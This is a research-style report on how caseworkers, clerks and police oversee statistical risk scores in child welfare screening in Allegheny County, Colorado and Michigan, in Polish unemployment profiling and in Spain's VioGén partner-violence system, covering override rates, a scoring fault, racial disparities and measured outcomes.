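In the tool's first two years, the only default was to investigate, and it applied when any child's removal score was 18 or more. The county's 2019 summary reports that the final decision agreed with this default 61 percent of the time. The 2024 review cites an earlier study by Chouldechova and colleagues (2018), in which supervisors left roughly 75 percent of these defaults in place. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) and *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) report rates between these two.

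| Source | Period | Referrals counted | Default held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and colleagues, as the county reports them | 2018 or earlier | Defaults that supervisors could override | about 75% |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | August 2016 to December 2017 | Discretionary, with a score on screen | 66% |
| Cheng and Chouldechova | December 2016 to July 2018 | Discretionary, with both the displayed and the correct score on record | 63% |
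| Allegheny County Department of Human Services | December 2016 to November 2018 | All that the software marked for investigation | 61% |

Agreement is lower in later periods, perhaps because staff became more willing to override the default. The definitions may explain the decline equally well. The county counted every marked referral whose outcome differed from the default, which could include cases that staff closed after a short home visit without considering it an override. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that investigations of high-scoring families jumped in the month the tool arrived and stayed up. Supervisors probably rejected between a quarter and two fifths of the defaults, but it is uncertain whether the rate followed a trend within that range.

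Before the tool existed, staff already investigated 58 percent of the referrals that would have qualified for the default. Afterwards they investigated 71 percent, so the effect was about 13 cases in 100. This is much smaller than an agreement rate above 60 percent suggests, because staff would have investigated most of these families anyway. The overall rate of investigation stayed near 45 percent, probably because the county investigates as many families as its staff can handle. In Kentucky, by contrast, a low rate of agreement concealed a large effect on judges.

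Even the 13 points may not all be due to the tool. When the county introduced the tool, it also changed which families received a preliminary home visit and gave call screeners a larger role in recommending decisions.

### A fault that put wrong scores on the screen

The tool calculates its score by querying several databases while the screener works on the referral. Some of these queries wrongly returned zero, so a parent with three earlier referrals could be scored as if there had been none. Other inputs changed for ordinary reasons, such as staff later naming a different person as the alleged perpetrator, but De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores much less than the false zeros did.

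The fault was discovered some time after launch, and the county let researchers study it. They compared the values the system had used live with values recalculated later from the records. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly correct. The wrong scores were mostly too low, as one would expect when part of a family's history is missing, and the average displayed score was about a point too low. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, the county fixed the system in February 2019, and screeners had not known about the problem.

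De-Arteaga and colleagues examined 11,802 referrals from the tool's first 17 months, leaving out those that the law or an open investigation had already decided. Among referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and around 30 percent of the rest. If staff had simply followed the screen, the two rates would have been the same. When a referral should have triggered the default, staff were about as likely to investigate it if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as if the screen showed the correct warning.

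Staff also caught some errors in the other direction, even though overriding a default to investigate required a supervisor's approval. They still investigated 57 percent of the referrals that the screen wrongly marked for investigation, compared with 66 percent of all those it marked. Some of those investigations were probably reasonable, because a family with a true score of 15 may well need a visit, so the 57 percent figure overstates how often staff were misled.

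The simplest explanation is that screeners were reading the same records that the calculation had misread. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's real history in the county's data system. Suppose the correct score is 17, but the screen shows 12 because the calculation missed four earlier referrals. A screener who has just read about those referrals will be worried whatever the screen shows. The decision then looks like a correction of the score, although the screener may never have suspected an error.

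This affects how much credit oversight deserves. Someone who ignored the tool and relied only on the records would also have made decisions that tracked the correct score, because the correct score summarizes those records. But staff did not ignore the tool entirely. After launch, their decisions moved closer to the scores, as they investigated more of the highest-scoring cases and fewer of the lowest-scoring ones. Most likely, they gave the score some weight and their own reading of the records more. That is a good way to use a tool that occasionally has bad inputs, even if nobody spots them.

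The investigators' findings suggest that staff's departures from the screen were mostly sound. Among investigated referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county later provided services to more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. The investigators had not seen any scores. Few of the studies of bail or sentencing have a comparable check.

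The fault also shows how easily an analyst can misread overrides. At the same displayed score, staff were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate referrals involving Black children than those involving white children. That looks like bias in the use of discretion. But Cheng and Chouldechova found that white families' scores were more often too high, and once they allowed for the errors the gap shrank to 0.2 points. Part of what looked like harsher treatment was staff responding to risk that the screen had misstated. (After the repair a gap of 5.5 points remained at equal scores, though it nearly vanished when the researchers also accounted for the allegations and the makeup of the household.)

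Staff corrected many individual decisions for two and a half years without discovering that the system was broken. The tool showed them a score without listing the facts behind it, so a screener who knew of three earlier referrals could not see that the tool had counted none. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but warn that a neat list might have led screeners to stop opening the original records.

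### Whether staff would catch errors under a stricter duty

Allegheny's screeners had advantages that few other overseers have. A referral took them 25 to 35 minutes on average, from the call to the finished report, while a bail decision may take only a few minutes. They could look up almost everything the tool used, and they also had the caller's account. Experienced screeners had also made these decisions for years without a score.

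The best evidence on a stricter duty comes from Cheng and Chouldechova, who compared referrals with and without the default using records from December 2016 to July 2018. They held constant the displayed score, the allegations, the supervisor and other facts. Where no default applied, staff were about 14 percentage points more likely to investigate if the displayed score was too low than if it was correct, and this difference was nearly the same for senior, newer and temporary screeners. The difference was only 2 to 6 points where the default applied.

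That comparison exaggerates the weakening, because a score already displayed at 18 or above can be only a point or two too low. Scores that are too high are a better test because only they trigger a default by mistake. When the displayed score was too high, supervisors were 5 percentage points less likely to approve the investigation if a senior screener had handled the referral, but no less likely if the screener was newer or temporary. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that senior staff may be better at arguing against a default. However, the sample has only 1,494 referrals, and the differences between the groups of screeners are not statistically significant.

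Newer screeners also generally follow the score a little more closely. Among otherwise similar referrals, each extra point on the scale raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for those who started after the tool arrived. From the bottom of the scale to the top, the chance rose by about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for newer ones. If newer screeners are relying more on the score, and the gap isn't just due to different caseloads, the county's protection against bad scores will weaken as the screeners trained without the tool leave.

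Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed Allegheny County's screeners. According to the county Department of Human Services' summary of the study, some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree with it. Despite their training, screeners did not know which facts the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different data to see what would change, and one asked a researcher to explain the tool. Screeners also felt that the county discounted their feedback.

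The county summarizes this study in a defense of its own tool, and concludes that the tool's use has been "prudent". But the complaints it reproduces are more credible because they go against its interest. They are also consistent with the records. Pressure and extra work make it harder, but not impossible, to override a score, so one would expect staff to reject the clearest mistakes and let doubtful ones through. Kawakami and colleagues found that screeners decided whether to trust a score by building a story from the details of the allegation. That is a sensible way to use information the tool lacks, but screeners need time to do it.

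A rule that required written reasons for overrides, or counted overrides in performance reviews, would probably lead to fewer corrections than the researchers observed in 2016 and 2017. Replacing the number with the label "high-risk protocol" may have a similar effect, because screeners who want to argue against the default can no longer see whether the family barely reached the threshold. Nobody has tested either change in Allegheny. Access to the original records seems the more important protection, since staff could not have corrected the false zeros without it, even if they were free to disagree with the score.

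### Whether the tool improved decisions

The county reports that before it adopted the tool, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Those figures rely on the tool's risk scores, so they cannot prove that the screeners were wrong. Researchers have since studied whether children fared better once staff had the score.

The first evaluation, which the county commissioned from Stanford University, compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 from after. In its summary, the county stresses that staff identified more children who needed services without investigating many more families. But children whose referrals staff closed were no less likely than before to be reported again within two months, and those aged 4 to 6 were slightly more likely. The county had just stopped requiring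 a home visit for that age group, which is a more likely cause than the score. The full evaluation, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), is more direct than the summary, finding that the tool and its accompanying policies "may have slightly decreased accuracy" on one measure.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) evaluated the LASSO version in a follow-up by the same university, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*. They found that the chance of an investigation rose by about 2 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase among referrals under the high-risk default. Removals within 180 days of an investigated referral fell by 2.7 points, and new reports became slightly less common. But investigators opened cases for a smaller share of the families they visited, the reverse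 of the first evaluation's finding. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince caution that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of simultaneous policy changes, or tell what would have happened without COVID-19.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan focused on race. More than half of the county's referrals involve a Black child, although only 13.5 percent of its population is Black. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child. After the county adopted the tool, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31 percent. Among similar referrals with equal scores, the gap narrowed by 3.1 points from 6.4.

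The change was largest where the default applied. For scores of 18 to 20, the gap fell by 6 points, or about 65 percent. A default can narrow the gap by making staff rely less on habit, because they have to justify closing a high-risk referral whether the family is white or Black. The narrowing lasted in this group, but across all referrals the gap fell sharply in the tool's first year and then partly returned.

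The gap in removals within three months also shrank, by 1.7 points or 48 percent, though this estimate is less certain. The county's 2024 review reports larger reductions from an earlier version of the study, 83 percent for the gap in investigations at the highest scores and 73 percent for the gap in removals. The published figures are more reliable. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county and still work with it, which they disclose.

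Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked for both missed cases and unnecessary investigations. They counted a closed referral as a missed case if a child went into foster care within six months. Missed cases fell by 22 percent among white families and 11 percent among Black families, and the reductions came at the highest scores. At those scores, the default caught children whom staff would have overlooked, but it also led to more investigations that ended without a removal. It is unclear whether those investigations were wasted, since an investigation can bring help that makes removal unnecessary.

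If courts remove some children wrongly, a tool that predicts removals will learn to predict those mistakes, and an evaluation based on removals will count them as successes. Health records avoid this problem. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025), in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, compared children just above and just below the threshold at which the default takes effect. Those just above had fewer injuries and more preventive care in the two months after the report. Their parents were also more likely to go to jail, apparently because investigators discovered crimes. The benefit to the children is good evidence for investigating families near that threshold, but the jailing shows that a mistaken default can seriously harm a family.

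### A randomized trial without a default

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county, where staff had a much weaker duty to consult it. Teams of about five social workers meet there each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. Managers encouraged the teams to consult a score but did not require it. No score triggered a default decision, and nobody faced consequences for ignoring one. From November 2020 to March 2022, the software showed scores for randomly chosen households and withheld them for the rest. The trial covered 4,681 children.

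The Colorado tool, another LASSO regression, also predicts removal within two years on a scale from 1 to 20. A score of 20 meant a 48 percent chance of removal and a score of 15 meant 14 percent, so even children with the top score were slightly more likely to stay at home than to be removed. The tool did not use the allegation in the current report. The team heard it read out before anyone opened the score, so they always had important information that the tool lacked.

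The teams recorded the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it. They investigated the same share of families overall with or without scores, but children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in that group, a difference that is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The group also had 60 percent fewer children in the worst one percent of the index, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Because the families were randomly assigned and the hospital data came from outside the child welfare system, this is stronger evidence than Allegheny's comparisons over time.

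Teams with access to the score investigated more of the children who later proved to be in danger and fewer of the others, at many different scores. They did not investigate children with high scores more often, so the improvement did not come from following the score. Grimon and Mills analysed the teams' notes and suggest that, because the score summarized the family's history, team members were freer to discuss what had changed and how the new allegation fitted in. The gains were concentrated in complicated referrals. The notes give only indirect evidence of what team members were thinking, but the pattern is the opposite of deference to the score.

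Grimon and Mills also estimated that the county would probably have done worse than the teams did if it had made investigation mandatory above some score. In Allegheny, the default produced much of the benefit, but screeners there had been closing a quarter of the highest-scoring referrals, and the default let supervisors reject a good share of the cases it selected. Neither result supports a rule that nobody can override. A default may help where staff often overlook serious histories, while a team of five with time to talk may need only the information.

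The finding on race is weaker in Colorado, where Black children made up only 4 percent of the sample. Teams with the score investigated low-scoring Black children less often than teams without it, at rates closer to those for other low-scoring children.

Another randomized study had a somewhat different result, in that decisions did move with the score. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) gave supervisors in Northampton County a score alongside the usual records for some of 4,752 referrals. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest, and later reports of maltreatment still fell.

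Evidence from a wider area is more mixed. Eiermann's *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* covers more than a million investigations in 121 counties and finds that predictive tools reduced confirmed findings of maltreatment among Black and Hispanic children but increased them among high-risk children. Those tools were used during investigations, a stage from which Allegheny deliberately excludes scores.

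### Michigan: a risk level that helps decide the legal category

In Michigan, the duty is generally understood to come from the Child Protection Law, and it applies after the investigation. For most of the past quarter-century, the law has sorted investigated cases into five categories, from the least serious, Category V, for cases without evidence of abuse or neglect, to Category I, which requires a court petition. Between these two, if a preponderance of the evidence shows abuse or neglect, a "structured decision-making tool" helps decide the category. Low or moderate risk points to Category III, where the family needs community services, and high or intensive risk points to Category II, where the state must open a protective services case.

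In Michigan, two families with the same proven neglect can face different legal consequences because one has a higher estimated risk of future harm. Allegheny's score affects whether an investigator visits, but the investigator then decides what happened and what the family needs without knowing the score.

Michigan's tool is a checklist that a caseworker completes, with no machine learning. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services argues that such manual tools leave out relevant facts and include subjective questions, and that workers make errors when filling them in. The department has an interest in the comparison, but a California test it cites supports its case on accuracy. Of the 7 percent of children whom a predictive model rated riskiest, 74.9 percent went into foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group that the state's structured decision-making checklist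 rated riskiest.

Michigan's checklist also lets caseworkers get around the score in a way that Allegheny's screeners can't. A caseworker who thinks "high" is wrong for a family can answer a subjective question differently and get "moderate", without recording an override. A caseworker who wants the state to stay involved can raise the score the same way. These decisions would not appear in even a complete count of Michigan's formal overrides. An auditor could look for them by having a second person score the same files, or by checking whether an unusual number of families fall just below the cut-off between moderate and high.

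Discretion in Michigan has produced unequal results. Baron and colleagues, cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues, found that reports involving Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than reports involving white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19 percent of that disparity, so most of it arose later, when investigators and others dealt with the family. The study did not test whether the checklist reduced the disparity or contributed to it, as it could have if workers answered its subjective questions differently for Black families.

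## Poland: job centre clerks and the profiles of the unemployed

From May 2014 to June 2019, Polish job centres had to put every registered unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help that person could get. Software proposed a profile from a score, and a clerk accepted or changed it. In the early statistics, clerks changed fewer than 1 in 100 proposed profiles, a much lower rate than in any of the courts or child welfare offices described so far. But the clerks also entered most of the answers that produced the score so, like Michigan's caseworkers, they could change a result without recording an override.

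### What each profile opened and closed

Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r* (2018), the Constitutional Tribunal ruling that helped to end Poland's profiling system, describes the system in detail. Before the reform, job centre staff chose help person by person, and most registered people qualified for almost all of it, whether or not it was likely to get them a job. The government considered this inefficient. An act of March 2014 divided the help into three packages and required job centres to assign one to each person immediately after registration.

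| Profile | Intended for | Help available | Longest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find work quickly | Job placement; training, start-up money and vouchers only in "justified cases" | 180 days |
| II | People who need some support | Nearly everything the job centre offers | 540 days |
| III | People furthest from work, or apparently not interested in it | Special programmes, supported jobs, social cooperatives, group support; careers advice in "justified cases" | 720 days |

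In the first two years, about 70 percent of people were in profile II, about 30 percent in profile III and very few in profile I.

Unemployed people assigned to profile III were offered little in practice. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, job centres hardly ever ran the programmes reserved for this profile. *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) reports that internships made up 9.9 percent of the help recorded for profile II and 0.8 percent for profile III.

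Some people wanted profile III anyway, because it gave them free health insurance without requiring them to look for work. In the first half of 2019, 41 percent of people who registered gave health insurance as their main reason.

The duty to use a score came from a regulation, Minister Pracy i Polityki Społecznej's *Rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego* (2014), and not from the act, which did not mention one. The regulation required job centres to set the profile with the labour ministry's software. It listed factors to consider, such as age, education and willingness to adapt to the labour market, but did not specify any questions or points. A clerk could choose a different profile from the one the software proposed, but had to enter a detailed justification. Anyone who refused profiling lost their unemployed status.

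### Twenty-four questions

The score was a points checklist with no machine learning. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, explain that a group of civil servants wrote most of it and a statistician later made slight revisions. The ministry also adjusted the formula so that preset shares of the unemployed would fall into each profile. The total therefore did not estimate anyone's chance of finding a job. Without a predicted outcome to check, as there is with a bail score, it is hard to say when a profile was wrong.

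The software filled in eight of the 24 answers from the person's registration: age, sex, education, recent work experience, languages, disability, time out of work and past cooperation with the job centre. The clerk entered the other sixteen during an interview. Each answer carried 0 to 8 points, and more points meant lower "employability". Being a woman added one point. A total of up to 22 points put a person in profile I, 23 to 59 in profile II, and 60 or more in profile III.

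Many of the questions were about attitude. People who registered mainly to get job offers or training received no points. Those who registered mainly for unemployment benefit received 2 points, for health insurance 4, for social assistance 5 and for a pre-retirement benefit 8.

Clerks asked the questions as if they were open-ended, then matched each reply to a fixed list of answers. The ministry advised them to keep the list hidden so that people could not pick the answer that would help them most. When someone gave two reasons, such as "I need the insurance, but I'd like a course too", the software accepted only one, and the ministry's handbook left the clerk to decide which took priority.

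That choice could settle the profile. Suppose the person's other answers came to 56 points, and the clerk could honestly have entered either training or insurance as the main reason, given what the person said. Entering training left the total at 56 and put the person in profile II, where courses were available. Entering insurance raised the total to 60 and put the person in profile III, where they were unavailable.

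### Overrides in 0.58 percent of cases

Clerks changed the proposed profile in 0.58 percent of profilings, or about 1 in 170. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska take the figure from a 2015 ministry letter to job centre directors. They don't state the period it covers, but profiling began on 27 May 2014, so the period can't be longer than about nineteen months. The figure is consistent with AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, which cites early statistics of "just under 1 in 100". Another figure for corrected profiles is higher, but still below 4 percent, so 0.58 percent may not hold for all five years of profiling.

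By the ministry's count, 49.3 percent of counsellors (the clerks who did the profiling) had changed a profile at least once. This is compatible with the low overall rate of 0.58 percent. The average counsellor had 234 unemployed clients in 2014, so that rate works out to between one and two changed profiles per counsellor. Few counsellors can have changed profiles often.

Practice also varied between offices. Trybunał Konstytucyjny cites data that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, collected from 35 job centres in 2015. Clerks in some offices changed profiles fairly often and on their own initiative, while clerks in others almost never did, or did so only when the unemployed person asked in writing. Offices with similar numbers of clients differed considerably, which suggests that local management had a strong influence.

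AlgorithmWatch attributes the low rate mainly to lack of time, but also to fear of repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision. The working conditions make both explanations credible. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each of the clerk's sixteen questions. A clerk who wanted a different profile also had to write a justification. The software displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded all changes of profile, and the ministry could check them.

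Clerks could accept the proposed profile without explanation, and the unemployed person had no separate right of appeal against it. In terms of the threshold model, clerks faced extra effort and possible blame for overriding a profile, but very little of either for following a wrong one.

The ministry's training material may also have discouraged corrections. It said that clerks could change a profile when they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and answers. This presents the override as a defence against dishonest applicants, so clerks trained on it might not have thought to look for mistakes in the tool.

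### What the low rate could hide

*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), the main study of the clerks' oversight, draws on interviews, documents and statistics. It found that clerks were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it, so trust in the computer does not explain the 0.58 percent figure. It attributes the reluctance partly to policy and to the way job centres were organised, and found that clerks also worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. A later article, *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), adds professionalism and the technology itself to these influences, and argues that earlier research had concentrated on the mental limits that make people rely too much on machines.

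A 2016 ministry survey also suggests that clerks who accepted the computer's profile did not necessarily agree with it. More than half of the 327 job centres that replied found the system too inflexible, and said that the closed list of help for each profile sometimes prevented them from acting effectively. Clerks could have changed a person's profile to get around this. The survey is only indirect evidence, though, because it asked offices rather than individual clerks, and the offices complained more about the packages of help than about who received which.

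Some clerks chose the profile themselves and recorded answers to match. The questionnaire listed 22 possible difficulties in finding work, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how counsellors handled the cases of homeless people. One entered "too much competition" if the only problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and poor self-presentation if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to look for a second difficulty that was on the list. Counsellors could also decide that a homeless person belonged in profile III and ensure that result whatever the score. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that some clerks adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected.

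If clerks often adjusted answers in this way, they exercised far more judgment than the override rate shows. In a hypothetical 1,000 profilings, if clerks recorded changes in 6 cases and adjusted the answers in 60 others, the true rate would be 6.6 percent, eleven times the official one.

But this kind of judgment is a poor safeguard. A clerk could choose answers to get somebody onto a course, or to get rid of a client who seemed likely to need a lot of help. One counsellor called not having to take care of people in profile III "a big plus". Nobody had to give reasons for an answer, and a reviewer could not easily check it. The labour minister in effect conceded this by opposing a right of appeal on the grounds that an appeal body would have to assess an unrecorded conversation. Hidden corrections also made the tool look better than it was, because clerks appeared in the ministry's records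 to agree with it.

Other clerks probably accepted the profile because it made little difference to what they did next. Flaszyńska writes that profiling became routine. Almost all help was open to people in profile II, but there was not enough money for everybody, so the important decision was a clerk's later choice of who would get a place. A clerk could also offer people in profile I much of the same help by calling the case justified. One manager encouraged staff to do this for the most motivated clients, since job centres earned bonuses when the people they helped found work.

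For these two profiles, the override rate shows little about oversight, because clerks were using their judgment at a stage that the score did not control. The check was weakest for people in profile III, who had the most to lose from a wrong profile. That profile left much less room for exceptions, so a clerk who treated it as a formality was also shutting the person out of ordinary training and subsidised work, possibly for up to 720 days. A job centre could set a new profile sooner if the person's situation changed, but somebody had to notice the change and act on it.

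Niklas found that many clerks simply deferred to the computer as the definitive decision-maker, while others treated the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis. It is uncertain how common each habit was. Checking whether total scores cluster around 60, as suggested for Michigan's cut-off, would help, but it could not show who had steered the answers. The questionnaire began circulating online, and some people learned which answers would put them in profile III and make the job centre lose interest in them.

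### How the system ended

In the 2016 survey, 44.6 percent of job centres said profiling did not help them direct assistance better, almost 35 percent found it useful, and the rest could not say. Four in five wanted the rules changed, and 87.8 percent thought the law had matched the wrong kinds of help to the profiles.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office reached similar conclusions in 2019. According to Flaszyńska's summary of its report, in most of the job centres it inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some questions. There were also doubts about how to interpret the suggested answers, which could lead to the wrong profile. These problems arose in the step that depended most on clerks. The auditors also concluded that compulsory profiling got in the way of treating people as individuals. According to AlgorithmWatch, the audit found that the system could lead to discrimination,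 because the rules scored women differently from men and put single mothers, disabled people and rural residents at greater risk of profile III.

The Human Rights Commissioner, Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich (2016), had already raised objections in December 2014 and March 2015 before bringing a legal challenge to the Constitutional Tribunal in December 2016. The commissioner's two main complaints were that people had no adequate way to contest a profile and that parliament had let the minister decide which personal data job centres would collect for profiling. The commissioner's short English notice, *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*, mentions only the use of personal data without appropriate guarantees.

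That complaint succeeded. On 6 June 2018, the court ruled unanimously that the provision giving the minister this power was unconstitutional, but allowed it to remain in force for twelve months after publication of the judgment. It rejected the other complaint, holding that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile.

Trybunał Konstytucyjny had heard about the weakness of the human check but did not base its ruling on it. The data protection authority had warned that the act did not exclude profiles based solely on automated processing and lacked the safeguards that Polish and European law required for such decisions. The court also noted that no complete, current figures existed on how often clerks departed from the score. But parliament could have met the constitutional objection by writing the list of data into the act, without changing the questionnaire, the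 cut-offs or the on-screen warning.

Parliament abolished profiling instead, through an act of 26 April 2019 that took effect on 15 June. Job centres could again offer any form of help to any unemployed person. The ministry kept the questionnaire in its software as an optional interview aid and left the formula for its two scales unchanged, but clerks no longer had to calculate a score.

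## Spain: police officers and the risk score for victims of partner violence

In Spain, a system called VioGén computes the risk level of a woman who has reported her partner. A police officer who disagrees with the level may raise it but not lower it, whereas a Polish clerk could move a person into any of the three profiles. The Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007, after a 2004 law on gender violence, which Spanish law defines as violence by a man against a woman who is or was his partner. Police use the system everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, and by January 2025 they had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments.

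### The form and the levels

The duty to use VioGén comes from the ministry's orders to the police. The current order, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect on 30 June 2025. Officers must assess the risk with the ministry's standard forms in every case of gender violence, even if the woman files no complaint. They must do so before she leaves the station, and can then redo the assessment for up to 72 hours as they learn more.

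The officer, never the woman, fills in the form. The ministry's manual for the version introduced in 2019, Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), lists 35 indicators, including threats that have escalated in the past six months, suicidal thoughts in the aggressor, and the woman's belief that he could kill her. Each indicator has a fixed weight, and the software adds up the weights of the indicators the officer marks as present. According to the 2025 instruction, the system uses no machine learning and its cut-offs do not change with use.

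Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports the cut-offs below, which come from the 2016 form. The review times come from the 2025 instruction and apply to cases that continue without a new incident.

| Level | Points on the 2016 form | Next review | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible (until 2025) | up to 9.353 | | |
| Low | up to 21.886 | 60 days, or 90 if no court measures are in force | Emergency numbers, safety advice, calls or visits |
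| Medium | up to 34.715 | 30 days | Occasional patrols at home, work and the children's school; a refuge place if needed |
| High | up to 45.284 | 7 days | Sometimes a police escort |
| Extreme | above 45.284 | 72 hours | Round-the-clock police protection |

According to Eticas, the developers chose these cut-offs so that few dangerous cases would fall in the lowest level and most of the serious ones above medium, but also so that the number of cases in each level would suit the resources available for protection. A woman's level therefore depends partly on how many women the police can protect. An officer who thinks she needs more protection than her level provides may accept the estimate of her risk and object only to how protection is rationed.

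### Officers may raise the level but not lower it

Under the instruction, officers may raise the level ("al alza") if they judge that the woman needs better protection because of signs that the form's indicators do not reflect. The same rule applies at every later review and was already in the 2020 manual. Another passage of the instruction describes the power more broadly, with the officer making the final decision "in agreement or disagreement" with the system, but only within the protocol's rules.

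The measures attached to each level are compulsory and immediate. On the opening section's scale of duties, the computed level is a binding minimum and a default that officers may raise.

A rule that lets officers raise the computed risk level but not lower it protects women from officers who do not believe them. One of the 31 women whom Eticas interviewed said an officer had called her a liar, and she waited twelve hours at the station for the next shift so that she could file her report with somebody else. Another said police in one city had told her to go back to her country. She reported the violence in a different city, where her score was high. The rule also stops an overstretched station from cutting its workload by downgrading cases.

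But the rule protects only the calculated result. The officer still decides whether to mark each indicator as present, absent or unknown, so a sceptical officer can produce a low risk level without overriding the result, much as caseworkers in Michigan and clerks in Poland could.

The rule also stops a good officer from correcting a level that is too high. If a malicious or mistaken report results in a high risk level, the unit must provide the full protection until a later assessment lowers the computed level. The follow-up form counts reassuring signs, such as an aggressor who has kept his distance. The ministry evidently considers a wasted patrol a much smaller mistake than a missing one. That is reasonable for one woman but harder to defend when all the women who need protection share the same few patrols.

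Raising a woman's risk level takes little paperwork, since the clauses that allow it do not require written reasons, but it creates more work, often for the officer's own unit. Moving her from medium to high means weekly reviews instead of monthly ones, plus extra compulsory measures. A police union told The New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims (*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024). In the threshold model, this workload is part of *k*, and it discourages the only kind of override that the rules allow.

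### Where the 95 percent figure comes from

The best-known figure about VioGén is that officers keep the risk level it computes in 95 percent of cases. Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, popularized the figure, and its web page *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk* presents it as one of the audit's most concerning findings. The audit took the figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona rather than measuring it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also traces it to a 2014 study.

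The form has changed three times since then. The 2016 version came into full use on 13 September of that year (Congreso de los Diputados, 2017), and further versions followed in March 2019 and June 2025. The New York Times attributes the 95 percent figure to officials but gives no date or count. The officials may have had newer data or may have been repeating the old number.

The audit also states at one point that 95 percent of police officers chose not to alter the score, which is different from 95 percent of risk levels being left unchanged. If every officer raised one level in twenty, 95 percent of the software's levels would stand, even though every officer sometimes overrode it.

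Taken at face value, the figure implies that Spanish officers changed levels almost nine times as often as Polish clerks changed profiles. It doesn't show automation deference, for the reason given in the opening section: agreement may simply be correct. A one-way rule also inflates agreement. Suppose an officer disagrees with 10 levels in 100 and thinks five are too low and five too high. The officer can raise the first five but has to leave the others, so the records show 95 percent agreement from somebody who disagreed twice as often. (This applies to the 2014 figure only if the same rule was in force then.)

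What officers did with the other 5 percent matters more, but nobody has systematically studied how police use the tool in their decisions, according to the criminologist Juan José Medina in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

### Women killed after a low score

The other famous figure is that 55 of 98 women killed by their partners or former partners had earlier been scored as negligible or low risk. The New York Times took the scores from reports that a Spanish judicial agency released almost every year from 2010 to 2022.

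The 98 are only some of the women killed after an assessment. The ministry counted 247 since 2007, out of 990 women killed by partners or former partners, and declined to release their scores. The other three quarters of the 990 had never entered the system, so officers had no score to override.

Fifty-five out of 98 sounds like the record of a useless tool until one asks how many women score low in the first place. Eticas reproduces official statistics in which the two lowest levels held between 87 and 94 percent of active cases in every year from 2015 to 2021. If the scores had nothing to do with killings and 90 percent of women were at those levels, about 88 of the 98 should have been there. The actual number was 55, and the other 43 came from the remaining tenth of cases. The risk for women at medium or above, relative to the rest, was then roughly

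(43/10) ÷ (55/90) ≈ 7.

The ratio is about 5 with 87 percent of cases at the lower levels, and about 12 with 94 percent. These figures are rough because the official statistics count active cases on a given date, many of which may have moved to a lower level after a review, while some of the 98 scores could be from first assessments. If only 70 percent of first assessments were low or negligible, the ratio would fall to about 1.8. But the police give more protection to victims with high scores, which should prevent some killings among them and make the scores look less informative than they are.

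More than half of these deaths occurred in the group that gets the least protection. A small risk across a very large group can produce more deaths than a bigger risk in a small one, so the figure is compatible with a tool that separates dangerous cases from others fairly well.

The ministry answered that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. Both are fair objections to judging the form by these deaths. The first is a weaker defence of the whole system, because police should have reviewed a case several times within a year if it stayed active. The ministry also said that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, and that about 0.03 percent of the 814,000 reported victims were killed after an assessment.

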